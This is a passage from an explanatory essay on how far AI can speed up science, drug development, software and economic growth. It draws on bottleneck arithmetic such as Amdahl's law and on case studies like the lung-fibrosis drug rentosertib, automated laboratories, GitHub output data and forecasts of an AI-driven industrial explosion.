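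Making design a hundred times faster saves less time than doubling the speed of testing. Even instant design would save only 11 days more than the hundredfold speed-up.

The rule limits how soon a drug arrives, but not how many arrive. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design meant that three in ten succeeded, patients would get three times as many new drugs, each after the same seven years. The evidence for this is slight so far. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that molecules discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate. Very few had completed the second phase, which starts to test whether a drug works, and about 40 percent of those had passed, close to the usual rate.

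The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, however good people become at everything else. Farmers, for example, became so productive that food now takes up a small part of most rich countries' spending, so another doubling of harvests would barely raise total output. If AI makes thinking cheap in the same way, economic growth will depend on whatever remains slow to improve.

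Their conclusion holds only if the slow tasks are essential. If people can replace a slow task with a fast one, for instance by simulating an experiment instead of running it, that task no longer limits progress.

### A growing backlog

Some scientists already report that testing lags behind ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

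Weitzman's arithmetic of ideas predicts this kind of backlog. A laboratory can learn faster even as its backlog grows, for example if it tests 20 percent more hypotheses than before but thinks of 50 percent more. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

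Scientists also use AI mostly for tasks that seldom limit the pace of research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Faster writing seldom makes an experiment finish sooner. Even so, 98 percent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

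Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, includes scenarios for how far physical work would limit scientific output. In one, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), AI does everything except the physical work and budgets stay the same. Output would then rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical tasks.

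If that 40 percent does not speed up at all, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its model holds the budget constant, so a laboratory could use the money it saves on thinking to hire more technicians. With current AI models and wide adoption, the estimated speedup is about 2 times in statistics and 1.4 times in chemistry. All these estimates come from a model that leaves out part of the cost of equipment and materials, and Anthropic sells the AI in question.

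### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is probably the best test so far of how AI affects a drug programme from start to finish. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. *AI Meets IPF*, a post by its developers at Insilico Medicine, describes it as the first drug to show promising results in patients after AI found both its target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. The company says the discovery work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021.

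Volunteers took the first doses later that year. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but only 18 patients received that dose.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the decisive trial on 7 July. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* reports that the trial should enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Even if every patient had started on 7 July, treatment would end in July 2027, more than five and a half years after the first human dose. Testing the drug in people will by then have taken more than three times as long as finding it.

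Only part of that delay comes from biology. Insilico had the main results of the earlier trial in November 2024, but the next one began 20 months later. That gap is longer than the 52 weeks for which the new trial will treat patients. Planning, fundraising and talks with regulators fill such gaps, and AI or better organisation could shorten them. The treatment period is much harder to shorten, because the disease progresses slowly and doctors need time to see whether the drug slows it.

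### Laboratories that run at night

Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the physical experiments that hold research back. One is the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose 2023 claim to have made 41 new materials did not hold up under reanalysis. Its robots mix powders, bake them, scan the products with X-rays and measure how well battery materials conduct ions. An AI agent then proposes the next experiment. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab now completes rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

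When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work often stops until a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. A laboratory that stood still half the time would still be 50 times as fast as a person, so these failures matter less than misreading the results. *Nature* took about two years to correct the paper on the disputed materials.

Other automated laboratories have run very large numbers of simple experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by about 40 percent. The task suited automation because each reaction fits in a tiny well, finishes within hours and gives a number that a machine can read.

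James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. A hundredfold speed-up in mixing powders therefore does little to speed up research on how mice age.

### From code to finished software

AI's speed might be expected to carry over fully to finished software, because making software doesn't involve factories or patients. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows activity after a developer had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete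 to agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work between the stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort. When it is above 1, more AI can raise output without limit. When it is below 1, there is a ceiling. If machine output M and human effort H count equally at one stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

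output = ((M^(−3) + H^(−3))/2)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and H stays there, doubling M raises output by 21 percent, and raising M to infinity raises it by only 26 percent. Amdahl's law is the same formula with −1 in place of both −3 and −1/3, and it has a higher ceiling of twice the original output. This example uses simpler numbers than the study, but it shows how a seventeenfold increase in code can lead to 30 percent more releases.

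Consumers may be a further bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them. The data can't show which, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves.

These results cover tools from 2022 to early 2026, and a better model could review code as well as write it. A company can hand human review over to a machine as soon as it trusts the machine enough, which it can't do with a 52-week trial. The study shows that bottlenecks outside the laboratory matter too, but gives little evidence of how long they will last.

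### What has reached the economy

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through spending on data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have performed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that was imported equipment, which does not count towards American GDP. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

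This estimate covers the effects of building AI but not the benefits of using it. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, also finds small effects so far. It attributes most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

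Businesses are adopting AI quickly, from a low base. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. The bureau's figure was below 4 percent in autumn 2023, although it has since broadened the question. Many firms that count as users do little with AI. Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily.

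Factory construction is not booming yet. Furman reports that spending on it, adjusted for costs, fell by 22 percent in a year. Data centres may be part of the reason, since heavy borrowing and spending on them push up interest rates and make other buildings more expensive to finance. The end of an earlier wave of subsidised chip and battery plants probably contributed too.

### Adoption over decades

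These figures are consistent with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people learn, organisations change their routines and institutions write new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they call it "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity.

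One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but when outside researchers tested it at a large hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little use as an early warning. Because such mistakes can kill, hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly, even when it does well in tests.

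Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened in 1882, electric motors drove only a little over half of American factory machinery. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, explains that manufacturers had arranged their factories around large central engines that drove machinery through belts, so the new motors helped most where owners were willing to redesign the factory.

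The comparison has a weakness, because an AI agent, unlike a motor, can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and plan the new factory layout. If a lack of expertise delays adoption, AI could shorten the delay. It would help much less where the delay comes from distrust, legal liability or machinery that still has years of use left.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson, whose estimates of the returns to AI research appear above, expects much faster change once AI can do all mental work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages.

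In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through headsets or phones. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The estimate combines a doubling in each worker's output, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a doubling in the number of manual workers. These factors are rough, and their product is 12 rather than 10. The doubling per worker is based on the observation that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as the average one.

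In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build structures within the limits of physics, much as Drexler imagined. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

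Even Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to move more slowly than software. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI programs double in efficiency in a year or less and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, but that robots take perhaps one to four years. Robots also take longer to build other robots than AI takes to improve AI.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method, concluding from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This makes one year a more credible estimate of how quickly output could double if machines did all the work. It doesn't show that machines will soon be able to do all the work, and a single missing skill, such as repairing a jammed conveyor, could limit the whole system's output.

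Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They made 570,000 robotic arms, but that output doubles only every eight years. Humanoid production would have to double nearly 13 times to match the world's output of motor vehicles, roughly 100 million a year. That would take a little over six years at the present rate, or nearly 13 years if production doubled once a year. Epoch AI warns that the present rate comes from a tiny base and may not last.

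Historical cases give some evidence of how much urgency can help. In those most like this one, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Epoch AI calculates that with a similar speed-up, and with human managers and workers, mature types of robot might double every 10 to 16 months. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure, but theirs also includes the mines, power stations and factories that robots would need to build more robots, while Epoch AI's covers robot production alone.

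This forecast conflicts most clearly with Narayanan and Kapoor's in its first stage. A threefold gain from better-run organisations requires managers to hand over decisions to AI within a few years, and changes of that kind have usually taken much longer. The forecasts conflict less in the later stages, because Davidson and Hadshar assume an AI that can do all mental work, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will arrive soon.

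### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an intermediate estimate for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He argued that such AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100, and called this the "compressed 21st century".

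Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that experiments take time. He still expects a tenfold speed-up because, he argues, a few discoveries such as CRISPR account for much of the progress in biology, and people often make them long after they could have. Biologists first noticed the DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned the system into a tool for editing genes. More and better minds might have closed that gap without faster experiments.

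This is a good argument about discovery, but it is weaker for treatments. Under Amdahl's law, a ten-year programme can become ten times as fast only if the steps that AI cannot speed up take no more than one year in total. In the illustrative programme, testing and approval alone take seven years. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. When a drug works very well, trials can show it sooner, as they did for the Covid vaccines.

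Amodei's forecast runs from the date when AI of the kind he describes first exists, so it has not yet failed or succeeded. Anthropic's own later scenarios give a three- to fourfold gain for laboratory sciences if people still do the physical work. A tenfold gain therefore seems to require automated laboratories as well as better thinking.

### Where the forecasts part

Much of the disagreement is over how far simulation can replace experiment. Programs already replace many measurements of protein shape, but Codreanu told Hall that a prediction about what a protein does still has to be tested in a laboratory and in a living system. Regulators have begun to accept some substitutes for animal tests. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and other medicines in favour of methods that include computer models and laboratory-grown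 tissue. No regulator has accepted a simulation in place of the main human trial of a new drug, and nobody can yet simulate how a scarred lung changes over a year.

Companies can also run more trials at once, or use more patients to finish each trial sooner. The second option quickly becomes expensive. If a drug slows a disease at a steady rate, half the time produces half the difference between treated and untreated patients. If the random variation between patients stays the same, halving the trial's length therefore quadruples the number of patients needed. A trial like rentosertib's, with 320 patients over 52 weeks, would need 1,280 over 26 weeks or 5,120 over 13 weeks. Finding that many people with an uncommon disease might take longer than the time saved, and a short trial would miss side effects that appear late.

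Clinical trials can be very quick when the outcome they measure appears quickly. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments at the same time in hospitals across the country. Less than three months after enrolling its first patient, it reported that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. It could report so soon because doctors needed only 28 days to see who had survived. Ageing, Alzheimer's disease and lung fibrosis progress too slowly for trials to give an answer that fast, however much work is done in parallel. An early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood chemical, could shorten these trials, but researchers would first have to follow patients for years to show that the sign was reliable.

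Most of the time it takes to get a new drug approved goes into gathering the evidence regulators require, rather than into their review. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about a year and on a priority one within eight months. It can move much faster for a single patient, and took about a week to let KJ Muldoon's doctors treat him with an untested gene editor. In November 2025 the agency's leaders proposed a route for approving similar personalised treatments on evidence from a handful of patients.

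Rules about land, power lines and pollution may matter more for factories than drug approval does for medicine, and these rules will differ between countries. In their conversation, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. If one large country allowed rapid building, slow adoption elsewhere would no longer slow the whole world.

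Energy already limits the expansion of AI. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) finds that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites has become as important as better chips and models. He estimates that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, at a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt. If these data centres ran continuously, they would use roughly as much electricity as all American homes use now. Money and demand are plentiful, but grid connections and power stations take years to build.

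An industrial explosion would need far more power. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from the Sun as people now use. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would equal that amount in less than 13 years. Long before then, industry would have to cover much of the planet with solar panels, find another energy source or move into space. Output therefore could not keep doubling every year for long on Earth, but five years of doubling would still multiply it 32-fold.
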